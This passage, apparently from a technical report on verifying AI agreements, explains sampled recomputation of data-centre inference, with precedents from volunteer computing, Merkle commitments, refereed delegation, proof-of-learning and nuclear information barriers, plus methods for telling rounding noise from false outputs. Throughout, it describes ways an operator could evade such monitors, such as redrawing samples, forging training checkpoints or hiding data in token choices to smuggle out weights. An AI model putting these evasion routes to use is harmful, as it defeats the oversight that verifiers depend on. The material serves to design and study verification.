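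*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) divides the computation even more finely. It splits a run of a 70-billion-parameter model into 163 chunks, always checks the first and last, and picks three of the other 161 at random. It checks the chunks with cryptographic proofs, but the sampling arithmetic is the same. A single false chunk among the 161 has a 1.9% chance of being picked, so it would take 160 independent audits of the same fault to have a 95% chance of catching it. Lim and Yong also warn that a false chunk need not correspond to a skipped layer or any fixed amount of saved work, so a limit on the number of false chunks doesn't translate directly into a limit on the number of forbidden requests.

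In a design based on network taps, the natural unit to sample is the group of packets covered by one hash. Choosing hashes at random samples long replies more often, because they fill more packets. It can also take a lot of computation, since checking a whole group of 150 packets could require 150 re-runs if each packet comes from a different reply.

If some requests use far more computation than others, each request's chance of being checked should be proportional to the computation it used. For example, if one request in a million conceals a job that uses 10% of the site's computing power, 3,000 checks spread evenly over requests have a 0.3% chance of selecting one of these jobs. With proportional sampling, the same number of checks is practically certain to select one. The operator declares how much computation each request used, so the verifier also needs an independent limit on these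 amounts, or a large job could pass as a small one.

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem, since containers hold different amounts of material. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* models a state that takes material by emptying as few containers as possible. Inspectors who assume every container holds the same amount may miscalculate how many falsified containers they have to find.

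### Sampling suspicious traffic more heavily

A verifier may also want to check some traffic more often, such as very long outputs or requests from the operator's own research staff. Suppose a tenth of the traffic looks risky, and the verifier uses half of its 3,000 checks there. If 0.1% of requests break the rules and all of them are in the risky tenth, the chance of detection rises from 95% to almost 100%. If they are all in the other nine-tenths, it falls to 81%. An operator who can guess the categories will put the forbidden work in the ones the verifier checks less often.

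In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) tested this kind of targeting on the fine-tuning of language models, in which a provider trains an existing model further for a client. They ranked training steps by how unusual the provider's reported figures looked, sampled the most unusual ones more heavily, and drew the remaining checks from the other steps. In runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, the unusual group contained 9 of the 15 steps where they had altered the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, but only 1 of the 15 where they had skipped the update.

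Xia and colleagues then set the number of checks so that each method had at least a 90% chance of selecting a tampered step, and timed the audits on a smaller model. They chose that number using their knowledge of where the tampering was, which a real auditor would not have. Targeting cut the median time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates, but took 38% longer than even sampling when skipped updates fell entirely outside the unusual group. The results support targeting as a supplement, with enough random checks on everything else to catch an operator who has learned what looks suspicious.

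### When a chance of exposure is enough

Sampling leaves some cheating undetected, so its value depends on how much the operator fears exposure. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) models a party that fears exposure, called a covert adversary, in cryptographic protocols where people who distrust each other compute a joint result from private data. Earlier work mostly assumed that participants either follow the rules but snoop, or will do anything. Aumann and Lindell place the covert adversary between these two and consider it a realistic model for business, politics and diplomacy.

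The deterrence factor ε is the minimum probability that honest parties detect an attempt to cheat. In one protocol with this kind of guarantee, a participant prepares several scrambled copies of a program, and the other opens all but one to inspect them. Three copies are enough for ε = 1/2, and ten for about 9/10, which is far more efficient than protocols that make cheating practically impossible. Sampled recomputation gives a much weaker guarantee for a single forbidden request, because ε can be no higher than the sampling rate, which might be one in 1,000 or one in 1.7 million. The chance of detection approaches 1 only when violations are repeated.

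At one check per 1.7 million requests, Cankaya's deterrence rule requires that an operator lose more from being exposed than 1.7 million times what it gains from a forbidden request. If the request is worth a dollar to the operator, a loss above $1.7 million deters even a single one. If it is worth a million dollars, perhaps because the reply contains a usable weapon design, the loss has to exceed $1.7 trillion. Sampling therefore deters bulk misuse much better than it deters rare, valuable acts.

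The penalty needed to deter cheating also depends on whether the cheater keeps the gain after being caught. Karamuk and colleagues assume that the cheater loses it. With a 10% chance of detection, the penalty must then be at least nine times the gain, compared with ten times if the cheater keeps it. The relative difference grows as detection becomes more likely. At 95%, a penalty of about a twentieth of the gain is enough if the cheater loses the gain, but the penalty must exceed the whole gain if the cheater keeps it. An operator that has already trained a forbidden model may well keep the benefit, because no one can easily take away what its researchers learned.

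These calculations assume one draw per record. Karamuk and colleagues show that an operator who can secretly take several draws and present the best is much more likely to escape detection. With ten bad items in a set of 1,000 and a 10% sample, five attempts raise the chance of escape from 35% to 88%. For a single bad item, they raise the penalty needed for deterrence from 9 to 99,999 times the gain from cheating. Their remedy is to register one commitment under a name fixed in advance and then let a public source of random numbers pick the sample. An operator who abandons an unfavourable draw fails the audit. In the tap-based designs, the verifier already holds the only valid set of hashes, so the operator can't redraw in secret, as long as reporting an equipment failure doesn't entitle it to a new draw.

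The loss from being caught is the hardest quantity to estimate. Commercial systems can set it by contract. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service for checkable inference whose operators put down a deposit and lose it if a committee re-runs a disputed request and gets a different output. The paper concludes that cheating has a negative expected value at any reasonable rate of challenges, but at a 1% rate this is true only if the deposit is more than 99 times the gain from cheating. *Trusting What You Cannot See* relies on reputation instead, claiming that a single detection permanently destroys trust. That is plausible for a cloud provider whose customers can easily move to a competitor.

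A government that catches a rival state cheating has no deposit to seize and cannot switch to a different treaty partner. It may prefer to keep a flawed agreement, especially if the alternative is an unrestrained race. It may also struggle to convince third countries with a brief verdict from a sealed server. Cankaya cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence. If the operator expects such hesitation, it will fear exposure less than the treaty's penalties suggest.

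The gain could also be larger than any penalty. A state that believed a few months of secret work would give it a decisive lead might accept near-certain exposure afterwards. Retrospective checks deter such a state only if they find the violation before the lead becomes decisive, so the delay between a request and its re-run matters as much as the number of samples.

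## What earlier ways of checking untrusted computation does this draw on?

In the late 1990s, scientists began to borrow computing power from strangers over the internet, and they needed to know whether the strangers' machines had done the work. The best-known project, SETI@home, sent recordings from radio telescopes to volunteers' home computers, which searched them for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. Some of the results were wrong, which the project's retrospective, *SETI@home* (2025), attributes to overheated hardware, bugs in particular versions of the software, and volunteers who hacked the system to get credit for jobs they had not run.

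### Duplicate work and spot checks

The simplest check is to run every job twice. BOINC, the open-source software that SETI@home and most similar projects adopted, sends each job to two unrelated computers and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, a third computer runs the job, and so on until enough results match. The duplication uses half the available computing power.

*BOINC* (Anderson, 2019) describes a way to check results with less duplicated computation. The server counts how many results in a row each computer has got right. Once that count passes a threshold, the server duplicates only some of the computer's jobs, and the share falls towards zero as the count grows. In SETI@home, a computer that failed a check lost its trusted status until it had again returned a number of valid results.

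Relaxing the checks works well for volunteers because most of their computers consistently give correct results. But a government that plans to cheat could behave perfectly until the checks became less frequent. A verifier of AI data centres therefore can't lower the sampling rate very far in response to a good record.

Duplication also assumes that the two computers are independent. *Defeating Colluding Nodes in Desktop Grid Computing Platforms* points out that majority voting fails against malicious volunteers who coordinate their answers. In a data centre, one operator controls all the machines, so a second run on a neighbouring rack would not be an independent check. The re-run must use hardware that the operator does not control alone.

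BOINC's way of handling rounding differences applies here more directly. Projects can set a tolerance for comparing results, or sort computers into classes that calculate identically and send both copies of a job to the same class. Cankaya's manifest serves the same purpose by recording the chip type and software versions so that the recomputation server can match them.

Spot checks avoid most of the extra computation that duplication requires. Sarmenta's *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation* compares duplication with spot-checking, in which a supervisor repeats only a random share of the jobs. If a participant fails a check, the supervisor throws out all of that participant's earlier results and bans it from the project.

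Suppose 5% of participants are saboteurs, each participant handles 50 jobs, and the supervisor checks 10% of the work. By Sarmenta's formula, at most about 0.4% of the accepted results will be wrong on average, even if the saboteurs cheat at the rate that does the most damage. The checks make the work take 11% longer. Waiting for two matching results instead would at least double the work and leave an error rate of roughly 0.7% to 4%.

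Spot-checking does this well only because it bans the saboteurs it catches and throws out their earlier results. If saboteurs can leave and rejoin under a new name after a few jobs, they keep most of the benefit of cheating. An AI data centre can't change its identity so easily, but a verifier has no power to ban a rival state from computing. The verifier can do something similar to throwing out earlier results. After one failed check, it can go back through the stored hashes and challenge much more of the old traffic.

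### Planted answers

A supervisor can hide questions whose answers it already knows among the real work, instead of repeating jobs afterwards. *Uncheatable Distributed Computations* (Golle and Mironov, 2001) developed this idea for paid participants, who have a reason to claim credit for work they skipped.

Suppose a supervisor gives a participant the job of applying a function to a million inputs and reporting any interesting outputs. The supervisor secretly picks ten of the inputs, computes their outputs and sends these outputs, which Golle and Mironov call ringers, along with the job. The participant has to report which inputs produce them. If the function is hard to run backwards, the only way to find those inputs is to work through the million. A participant who skips a tenth of the work has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of finding all ten, and one who skips half has a chance of about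 one in a thousand.

A participant that knows there are ten ringers can stop once it finds the tenth. Adding fake ringers that match none of the inputs fixes this, because the participant can't tell when it has found all the real ones.

*Searching for High-Value Rare Events with Uncheatable Grid Computing* (Du and Goodrich, 2005) extends planting to catch "hoarding" clients, which do all the work but keep valuable discoveries for themselves. The supervisor plants decoys, called chaff, among the inputs. A client that hides its finds will sooner or later fail to report a decoy.

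A verifier of AI data centres could pose as an ordinary customer, send prompts for which it knew the approved model's replies, and check that the same replies came back. It would not need a sealed server to compare them, since it wrote the prompts itself. But it would need a trustworthy copy of the model, which the operator may refuse to provide. These planted requests also test only the model served to outsiders. An operator could serve the approved model to every customer and use a forbidden one for its own staff, whereas checks on recorded traffic can cover both customer and staff use.

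### Committing first and sampling afterwards

The closest precedent for sampled recomputation is a scheme that Du and colleagues published in 2004 for grid computing, where a supervisor splits a large job among many participants. Each participant commits to all its results before learning which ones the supervisor will check. The commitment uses a Merkle tree, which condenses any number of results into a single hash but still lets anyone check one result separately.

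Suppose the participant has computed eight results: 3, 8, 7, 1, 25, 16, 4 and 18. As a toy hash function, take the last two digits of 3*x* + 7*y*, where *x* and *y* are the two numbers to be combined. The first pair gives 3 × 3 + 7 × 8 = 65. The participant hashes the results in pairs, then hashes the hashes in pairs, until only one number remains:

| Level | Values |
|---|---|
| Results | 3, 8, 7, 1, 25, 16, 4, 18 |
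| Hashes of pairs | 65, 28, 87, 38 |
| Next level | 91, 27 |
| Root | 62 |

The participant sends the supervisor only the root, 62. The supervisor picks one result at random, say the second. The participant replies with that result, 8, and the three other numbers needed to compute the root, which are 3, 28 and 27. The supervisor repeats the second computation to confirm that the answer is 8. It then combines 3 and 8 into 65, 65 and 28 into 91, and 91 and 27 into 62. This matches the root the participant sent, so 8 was the value in the tree from the start.

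If the participant had skipped the second computation and entered a guess of 5, the root would have been 73. When the supervisor asks for the second result, the participant can still compute the correct value, 8, but the path from 8 leads to 62 instead of 73. With the toy function, the participant could hide the mismatch by sending 0 in place of 27, because 91 and 0 also combine to 73. A real hash function makes it infeasible to find such a replacement.

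The tree greatly reduces communication because each sampled result needs only one extra number per level, and the number of levels grows slowly, from three for eight results to 34 for ten billion. Murugesan and Du, in *Uncheatable Grid Computing and Its Application in Drug Discovery*, applied the scheme to software that scores how well two molecules fit together. For ten billion scores and 1,000 samples, sending every score to the supervisor would have taken 20 gigabytes, while the tree-based check took 0.53 megabytes. The supervisor had to repeat only one computation in ten million.

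They also adapted the scheme to a search in which each step builds on the one before, so checking a single step requires the state left by the previous steps. Each token a language model produces likewise depends on all the earlier ones, but the recorded text supplies most of what a re-run needs.

The scheme is weaker when a participant can guess results. A participant who does half the work and guesses yes-or-no answers for the rest has a 75% chance of passing each check, so catching them with 95% probability takes 11 checks. Five would be enough if guesses never succeeded. A Brown University report by Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues warns that a selfish contractor may exploit tasks on which some answers are more likely than others. For tasks such as testing whether a number is prime, Anderson recommends requiring extra output that depends on intermediate steps of the calculation. A long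 reply from a language model is hard to guess even without this extra output.

Systems that pay for computation still use random spot checks. In TIG's *Probabilistic Verification*, participants submit batches of solutions and must supply Merkle proofs for a random few. If half of a batch is fake, three samples have an 87.5% chance of exposing the fraud.

A variant by Du and colleagues derives the sample from the root instead of from a supervisor's challenge. The participant can then try different guesses until the sample contains only honest results, so each attempt has to require a lot of computation.

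Cankaya's design keeps the order of commitment, random challenge and re-run, but a network tap makes the commitment. The tap commits the operator to the traffic that passed along the cable, whereas a participant in grid computing commits to its own claims, which may not match what it did. This matters because the AI verifier is looking for other uses of the computers, while a grid supervisor wants only correct results and doesn't mind if a participant also uses its computer for other things.

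### Checks that cost less than the work

Belenkiy and colleagues note that for many tasks, verifying an answer takes as much work as computing it again. Theorists have looked for tasks where it takes less. Blum and Kannan (1989) formalized this search in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*. Their checker tests a program's answer to one input, so nobody has to prove that the whole program is correct. It may run the program on other inputs to do this. With high probability, the checker accepts the answer if the program is correct on every input, and reports a fault if the answer is wrong.

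Multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) is an example that matters for AI, because language models spend most of their computation on it. Someone claims that

| *A* | *B* | claimed product *C* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 2 | 5 6 | 19 22 |
| 3 4 | 7 8 | 43 51 |

The last entry should be 50. In the 1970s, the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a method that can detect such an error without repeating the multiplication. The checker picks a random list of zeros and ones, multiplies *B* by it, multiplies *A* by the result, and compares this with *C* times the list. With the list (0, 1), using *B* and then *A* gives (22, 50), but using *C* gives (22, 51), which exposes the error. With the list (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43), so the checker misses the error.

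A wrong product has at most a one in two chance of passing the check with each random list, so its chance of passing with 20 lists is less than one in a million. Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns by the ordinary method takes a trillion multiplications, while checking the product takes about 300 million for each random list.

Some checkers don't read the whole answer. *Spot-Checkers* (Ergün, Kannan and colleagues, 1999) compares its checkers to highway patrols that stop cars at random points to deter bad driving. For problems such as sorting, they take much less time than reading the input and output would, but they establish only that an answer is reasonably correct, much as a clean sample of AI traffic doesn't rule out a small share of violations.

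A chatbot's reply has no known property that would let a checker confirm with little computation which model wrote it. Freivalds' method could check the multiplications behind the reply, but only if the operator supplied the intermediate numbers, which network traffic doesn't contain. Rounding differences would also interfere with the exact comparison the method uses. Without a known shortcut, the checker falls back on recomputing replies, and recomputing only a sample keeps the amount of work manageable.

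### Two machines and a weak referee

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, showed that a referee with a slow laptop can judge between two machines that run the same long program and report different answers. Because the machines start from the same state and end in different ones, there must be a first step at which their states differ. The referee only has to find that step and run it.

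To find the step where the two machines diverged, the referee asks both for a hash of their state halfway through. If the hashes match, the machines diverged in the second half; otherwise, they diverged in the first. The referee then repeats this on the half where they diverged, and so on. For a program of a million steps, about 20 rounds isolate a single step. The referee runs that step to see which machine got it wrong.

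The client gets the correct answer as long as at least one server is honest, even if all the others collude, whereas majority voting fails once the dishonest servers outnumber the honest ones. Canetti and colleagues built a prototype for Windows programs and tested it on commercial cloud servers. The later journal article, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), added a one-round protocol that works only for a restricted class of computations.

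Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, adapted the method to machine learning. In their system, a client hires two or more providers to train a model, and they dispute the outcome in two phases:

1. Each provider sends hashes of its checkpoints, which are saved states of the model in training. The referee finds the first pair that differ. The providers re-run the stretch before it with more frequent checkpoints, until one training step remains.
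2. The providers break this step down into its individual operations, such as one matrix multiplication, and hash the inputs and outputs of each. The referee finds the first operation on which they disagree and, if necessary, computes it.

Running one operation takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model. The providers can repeat less of the training if they store more checkpoints. With 20 checkpoints at each level, they repeat less than 6% of the training and store a few hundred gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters. With 100, they repeat about 1% and store a few terabytes.

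The search works only if honest machines produce identical hashes, but different chips often add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding and therefore the hashes. Arun and colleagues' software library, RepOps, fixes the order on all chips, but makes computation slower. On one type of NVIDIA chip, inference with a 1-billion-parameter model took 58% longer and training took 67% longer. An 8-billion-parameter model took about twice as long to run. The library supported only one chip at a time and only 32-bit arithmetic, which is more precise and slower than what operators normally use. Even so, the whole method took less than ten times as much computation as the original task, compared with at least 10,000 times for cryptographic proofs.

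Refereed delegation would take too much computation to check all of a data centre's work, because a second provider would have to repeat everything. It fits better inside the sealed environment, where different parties' machines already re-run the same sampled request. Each party can regard its own machine as the honest one. If their outputs differ, Cankaya's design calls for an investigation, which a referee could narrow to one arithmetic operation. The referee would also have to be inside the sealed environment, because it would need to see that operation's inputs, which come from the secret weights or the user's prompt.

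### Re-running parts of a training run

In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed Proof-of-Learning, a way for developers to prove that they had trained a model themselves. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) explains that the developer keeps a transcript of the training run, consisting of the settings, the training data in order and a series of checkpoints. A verifier picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and repeats only the training between them. The re-run only has to end close enough to the recorded checkpoint, because rounding differences rule out an exact match on ordinary systems.

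Someone who had stolen the finished model would have to invent a plausible training history for it. Jia and colleagues expected this to take about as much computation as honest training, but other researchers soon found forgeries that took less. A forger can exploit the tolerance by declaring tiny training updates and placing fake checkpoints so close together that each gap is smaller than the tolerance. A re-run from one checkpoint will then land acceptably near the next. The verifier also re-ran only the segments with the largest changes to the weights, so a forger could do a few large updates honestly and fake the rest. Choosing segments at random removes this second weakness, but a forger could still exploit the tolerance.

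Shavit turned the idea into a proposal for enforcing rules on large training runs, between governments and companies or between rival states. It has much of the structure of today's designs:

- Software built into each AI chip saves a hash of the model weights in its memory at random moments.
- The chip's owner reports hashes of the training transcripts that explain these snapshots.
- Inspectors examine a random sample of chips for their stored hashes and for signs of tampering.
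- The owner takes the actual transcripts to a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster re-runs segments of the training and checks them against the rules.

Inspectors would have to examine a roughly fixed fraction of an owner's chips, though the fraction is smaller for a larger training run because it leaves snapshots on more chips. Shavit calculates that an owner of 100,000 chips would face about 24,300 chip inspections a year if the verifier wanted a 90% chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, within 30 days of its end. For a run about 30 times larger, the owner would face 771. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could catch runs of that larger size worldwide if there were ten million chips of a more advanced type, slightly fewer inspectors than the International Atomic Energy Agency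 employed in 2021.

A state that wants to hide a training run is harder to stop than a thief with a stolen model, because it knows the real transcript and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the training. Shavit defined the security that a protocol would need against such a state and left finding one to future research. One suggestion was to have the owner commit to the data and settings before training starts, when it can't yet know which weights the chips will record. This would not work where the training data are generated during the run, as when a model learns from its own attempts at a task.

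To check training claims with less compute, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed testing whether a checkpoint had "memorised" the data its developer claimed to have just used. A model tends to predict text better shortly after training on it, so a false claim about the data may show up in its predictions. Arun and colleagues class both this method and Proof-of-Learning as heuristics that are narrow in scope and lack rigorous guarantees. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) still listed proof of learning and the verification of training data as unsolved.

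Verde later removed the tolerance by making re-runs exact, though this slows the chips down, and the 2026 *ReplayAudit* experiments refined the choice of which training steps to repeat. Designs for AI agreements have mostly turned to inference first, because a chatbot's reply takes seconds to generate and its record is a few pages of text. Each checkpoint of a large training run can take up terabytes, and small numerical differences build up from step to step. Network taps also avoid Shavit's reliance on software inside the chips. Many existing chips can't support such software, and a state with unlimited physical access could probably defeat it.

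### Inspecting what the inspector must not see

In most of these schemes, the checker already knows the input. SETI@home's scientists sent out the recordings, and Verde's client supplies the training data. A cloud customer checking a provider re-runs a prompt that the customer wrote. An inspector of an AI data centre has to check a computation without seeing its input, and the nearest precedent comes from nuclear arms control.

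Inspectors who verify the dismantling of nuclear warheads need to know whether a sealed container holds a real warhead. The radiation that would prove it also reveals secrets of the weapon's design. From the late 1980s, American laboratories developed information barriers, which measure the radiation, analyse it inside a closed box and show only a green or a red light. CIVET, from Brookhaven National Laboratory, used a detailed gamma-ray measurement and a computer without permanent memory, so the data would vanish when it was switched off. TRIS, from Sandia National Laboratories, took a coarser gamma-ray measurement and compared it with a stored template from a reference warhead.

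Other systems test for attributes instead, such as whether an object contains plutonium of weapons-grade quality above an agreed mass. Recomputation resembles the template method, because it compares a recorded reply with the output of a reference model. Both methods show only that something matches the reference. Inspectors therefore need separate evidence that the reference warhead is real, and the verifier needs separate evidence that the declared weights belong to the model that passed its tests.

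Getting both sides to trust the box was harder than the physics of these measurements. The host country feared that the box might store or transmit the secret data, and the inspectors feared a hidden switch that would turn the light green for a fake. Each side therefore wanted to examine the electronics in private, but whoever had the box last could have altered it. Once the box had measured a real warhead, the host would not let it leave the site, so inspectors couldn't take apart the unit they had relied on.

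A partial answer is to build several identical boxes and let the inspectors choose at random which one to use and which to take home and dismantle. This catches tampering with individual boxes, but is much less effective if every box contains the same sabotaged chip, because a few altered transistors among millions are extremely hard to find.

Some researchers responded by making the electronics simpler. In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser presented an information barrier built around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II home computer. The chip's makers are very unlikely to have planned to sabotage a warhead inspection decades later, and the chip is simple enough to examine under a microscope.

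Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston had proposed in 2014 to keep the secret out of the electronics. The host loads radiation detectors in advance with the complement of the expected measurement, so that a genuine warhead brings every detector to the same total, which is all the inspectors see. The inspectors randomly choose which set of detectors goes with the reference warhead and which with the object under test, so the host can't prepare one set to suit a fake.

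A recomputation server can't copy the 6502 solution because it has to run a large language model. The 6502 has about 3,500 transistors, while the NVIDIA H200 chips in Amodo Design's pilot have about 80 billion each. In Cankaya's design, each party relies on its own machine, so the rivals don't have to agree on one trustworthy processor. But the operator has to let its decrypted data be processed on a machine that the verifier trusts and the operator may not.

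## Can a re-run tell numerical noise from a false output?

An honest operator could fail a re-run because a model does not always give the same reply to the same prompt. Tiny rounding differences can change one word, which then changes the rest of the reply. The recomputation server can flag only deviations too large for rounding to explain, or it can reproduce the original rounding and require an exact match. Both methods have worked in tests. The first requires less information from the operator but leaves more room for cheating.

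### Why honest runs differ

Chips store numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total even when the chip works correctly. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, includes a short program that adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and produces 102 different totals.

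A language model adds up thousands of products for almost every number it computes, and many parts of a chip share this work. The order of the additions depends on how the software divides the work. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the order changes mainly because the batch size rises and falls with demand. The software may split each sum among several parts of the chip to keep them all busy when the batch has two requests, but it can give each request's sum to a single part when there are two hundred. Changing the order can change the rounding, so the same prompt can produce different numbers when demand changes.

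If the batch size stays the same, the noise usually disappears. The lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on one chip and got identical results each time. Changing the hardware brings the noise back, because different generations of chips group their additions differently. New software versions can also change the order of the additions.

Most of these differences affect only the last digits of a token's score, but they matter when two candidates for the next token are almost tied. If the scores are 7.312 and 7.311, a shift of 0.002 can reverse their order. One run then produces "within thirty days" and the other "within a month", and each continues from its own text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the problem is worst in reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, so an early difference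 has more time to spread. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which a model with 235 billion parameters answered one prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different replies, even though it always chose the highest-scoring token.

### Seeds, and checking a reply in one pass

Most chatbots use random numbers to choose tokens. A formula generates these numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, adds a random number to each candidate token's score and picks the token with the highest total. A setting called temperature multiplies the random numbers, so a higher temperature gives more varied text and a temperature of zero removes the randomness.

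Say the reply about the rental contract has reached the words "The landlord must return the deposit within", and the temperature is 1:

| Candidate | Model's score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "30" | 5.00 | 0.90 | 5.90 |
| "thirty" | 5.20 | 0.30 | 5.50 |
| "fourteen" | 3.10 | 1.10 | 4.20 |

The model scores "thirty" slightly higher than "30", but the random numbers cause "30" to be chosen. A checker who knows the seed can reproduce the random numbers exactly, so only the scores can differ, usually by very little. Karvonen and colleagues found that honest runs with the same seed typically agreed on more than 98% of tokens.

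Without the seed, a checker can only test whether each token was likely. Karvonen and colleagues tried this weaker method on a model whose weights they had compressed to save memory. When they adjusted the temperature so that its text looked as likely, on average, as the original model's, detection fell almost to chance, though the seed-based check still worked.

The checker can feed the prompt and the recorded reply through the model together and get the scores for every position in one pass, because the reply already contains all the tokens. Generating the reply again would take a separate pass for each token. The single pass involves roughly the same arithmetic but keeps the chip much busier, and Karvonen and colleagues put the speedup at three to five times.

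Scoring the recorded text also keeps one difference from causing others later in the text. If the checker would have written "thirty" where the record has "30", it logs the mismatch and scores the next token as a continuation of "30".

### How large a deviation is suspicious?

Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, measures how far the recorded token was from winning. For each position, the checker computes

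gap = (ℓ_c + *T* × *g*_c) − (ℓ_r + *T* × *g*_r),

where ℓ is a token's score, *g* its random number and *T* the temperature. The subscript c marks the token the checker would have picked, and r marks the recorded one. In the example, the gap is 0 if the record says "30", 0.40 if it says "thirty" and 1.70 if it says "fourteen". The method caps very large gaps so that a few freak values can't dominate, averages the gaps over many tokens, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. The checker sets the threshold beforehand by measuring honest runs.

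An honest operator's gaps are rare and mostly small. When Karvonen and colleagues ran the open model Llama 3.1 8B on the same type of chip for the original run and the check, only one token in 1,000 had a gap above 0.12. With a version of the model compressed to 4 bits per weight, one token in 100 had a gap above 1.04. A single gap of 0.40 is therefore unusual but doesn't prove that the output is false, because an honest operator who serves millions of tokens will produce many gaps that large.

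The tests used Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 30 billion parameters. Each model answered 2,000 prompts with up to 512 tokens per reply. The honest runs used two types of NVIDIA chip, the A100 and the H200, and sometimes divided the model among four chips. The faulty runs each contained one deliberate error. The 30-billion-parameter model was the hardest to check. For that model, the table gives the smallest tested batch of tokens that was enough to separate faulty runs almost perfectly from honest ones, with false alarms on at most 1% of honest batches. The last column is for a second method, Activation-DiFR, which compares the model's internal values.

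| Error | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 100 tokens | not detected |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 1,000 tokens | 4 tokens |
| Stored results for earlier text compressed to 8 bits | 10,000 tokens | 16 tokens |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | not detected with 10,000 tokens | not detected |

The paper's headline figure is that Token-DiFR needs 300 tokens to detect the 4-bit model, but that figure doesn't assume a 1% limit on false alarms. With that limit, one 300-token reply is not quite enough, but three or four are. All these errors are subtle changes to the right model. A different model's output should differ from the re-run much more often and be easier to catch.

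Pooling thousands of tokens into one test works poorly if the operator cheats on only a few replies, because the honest replies dilute the evidence. If 1% of the replies came from the 4-bit version of the 30-billion-parameter model, the average gap would rise by only about 0.0005. The checker can reduce this effect by giving more weight to the largest gaps. In a simulation by Karvonen and colleagues, the ordinary average missed a fault that affected 1% of tokens, but a score based only on the most extreme gaps detected it reliably with 10,000 tokens.

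The tests also show that honest noise is hard to define. Karvonen and colleagues ran the 30-billion-parameter model with a second inference program, Hugging Face Transformers, using the correct weights and settings. Leaving aside tokens that the sampling rules would have excluded, the average gap was 0.06, compared with 0.05 for the 4-bit model under vLLM. A threshold loose enough to accept the second program would have missed much of the compression. The researchers left these runs out of their main honest group and say it is up to the user whether to accept such differences. In an international agreement, the two governments would have to negotiate which programs count as honest.

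Token-DiFR detected even the small temperature change within a few thousand tokens when the checker used the same type of chip, the same program and the same division of work as the provider. A verifier can make a tolerant check much stricter by copying the operator's set-up, even without reproducing every bit.

### Comparing internal values

A token carries little information about the calculation behind it. About 93% of the 4-bit model's tokens were the ones the correct model would have chosen, so those tokens do not help the checker tell the two models apart. Activation-DiFR therefore compares activations, the thousands of intermediate numbers a model computes for each token. Storing all of them would take far too much space, so the provider compresses them into a list of perhaps 8 or 32 numbers by multiplying them by a random matrix that the checker also knows. The checker does the same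 in its own run and measures the distance between the two lists. Random compression roughly preserves distances, so a large difference in the activations stays large.

This is why 4 tokens were enough to expose the 4-bit model. A provider using a compressed model to save money would also have to run the correct model to produce the right list, which would cancel the saving. That argument is weaker for a government, which may be willing to pay to run both.

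Matching activations also don't prove that the model generated the text. A provider could write any text, run it through the correct model and save the resulting activations. This is why Activation-DiFR missed the wrong seed in the table, and Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining it with Token-DiFR where the stakes are high.

TOPLOC (Ong and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier method of the same type. It records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer and encodes them compactly. Karvonen and colleagues report that its single threshold for all models fails to detect minor changes such as compressed weights. When they fitted both methods' thresholds to each model, Activation-DiFR needed 25–75% less data for the same accuracy. SVIP, a protocol from 2024, has the provider return processed internal values, which the user checks with a small, specially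 trained network. The user doesn't have to run the large model, but the result depends on how well the small network has learned to recognise the large model. A sealed server has the full model, so it doesn't need the small network.

Any method based on activations changes what the operator has to record. In a tap-based design, the operator would have to commit to the compressed activation values during the original run, just as it commits to the traffic.

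### How much can remain unexplained?

Wherever a tolerant check would accept more than one token, a dishonest operator can hide information in the choice of token. Rinberg and colleagues calculated an upper limit on this information that holds for any method of hiding it. They count how many tokens would pass at each position. A position with *A* acceptable tokens can carry at most log₂ *A* bits, so one acceptable token can carry nothing and eight can carry up to three bits. Adding up the positions gives the limit for the whole reply.

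They decide which tokens are acceptable by estimating how likely an honest run with the same seed is to produce each one, given normal rounding noise. About 0.1% of honest tokens still got the most suspicious score possible, so they added a second test based on the model's raw scores. In their main experiment, a token that fails the first test but is among the model's eight highest-scoring candidates counts as "suspicious" and can carry at most three bits of information. A token that fails both tests counts as "dangerous". They chose settings that labelled fewer than 0.5% of tokens suspicious.

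Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real chats. For the largest model, less than 0.5% of the possible information could remain unexplained in text that passed the check. They calculate that an attacker sending out a one-terabyte model from a site with about a terabyte of outgoing traffic a day would therefore need more than 200 days instead of about one.

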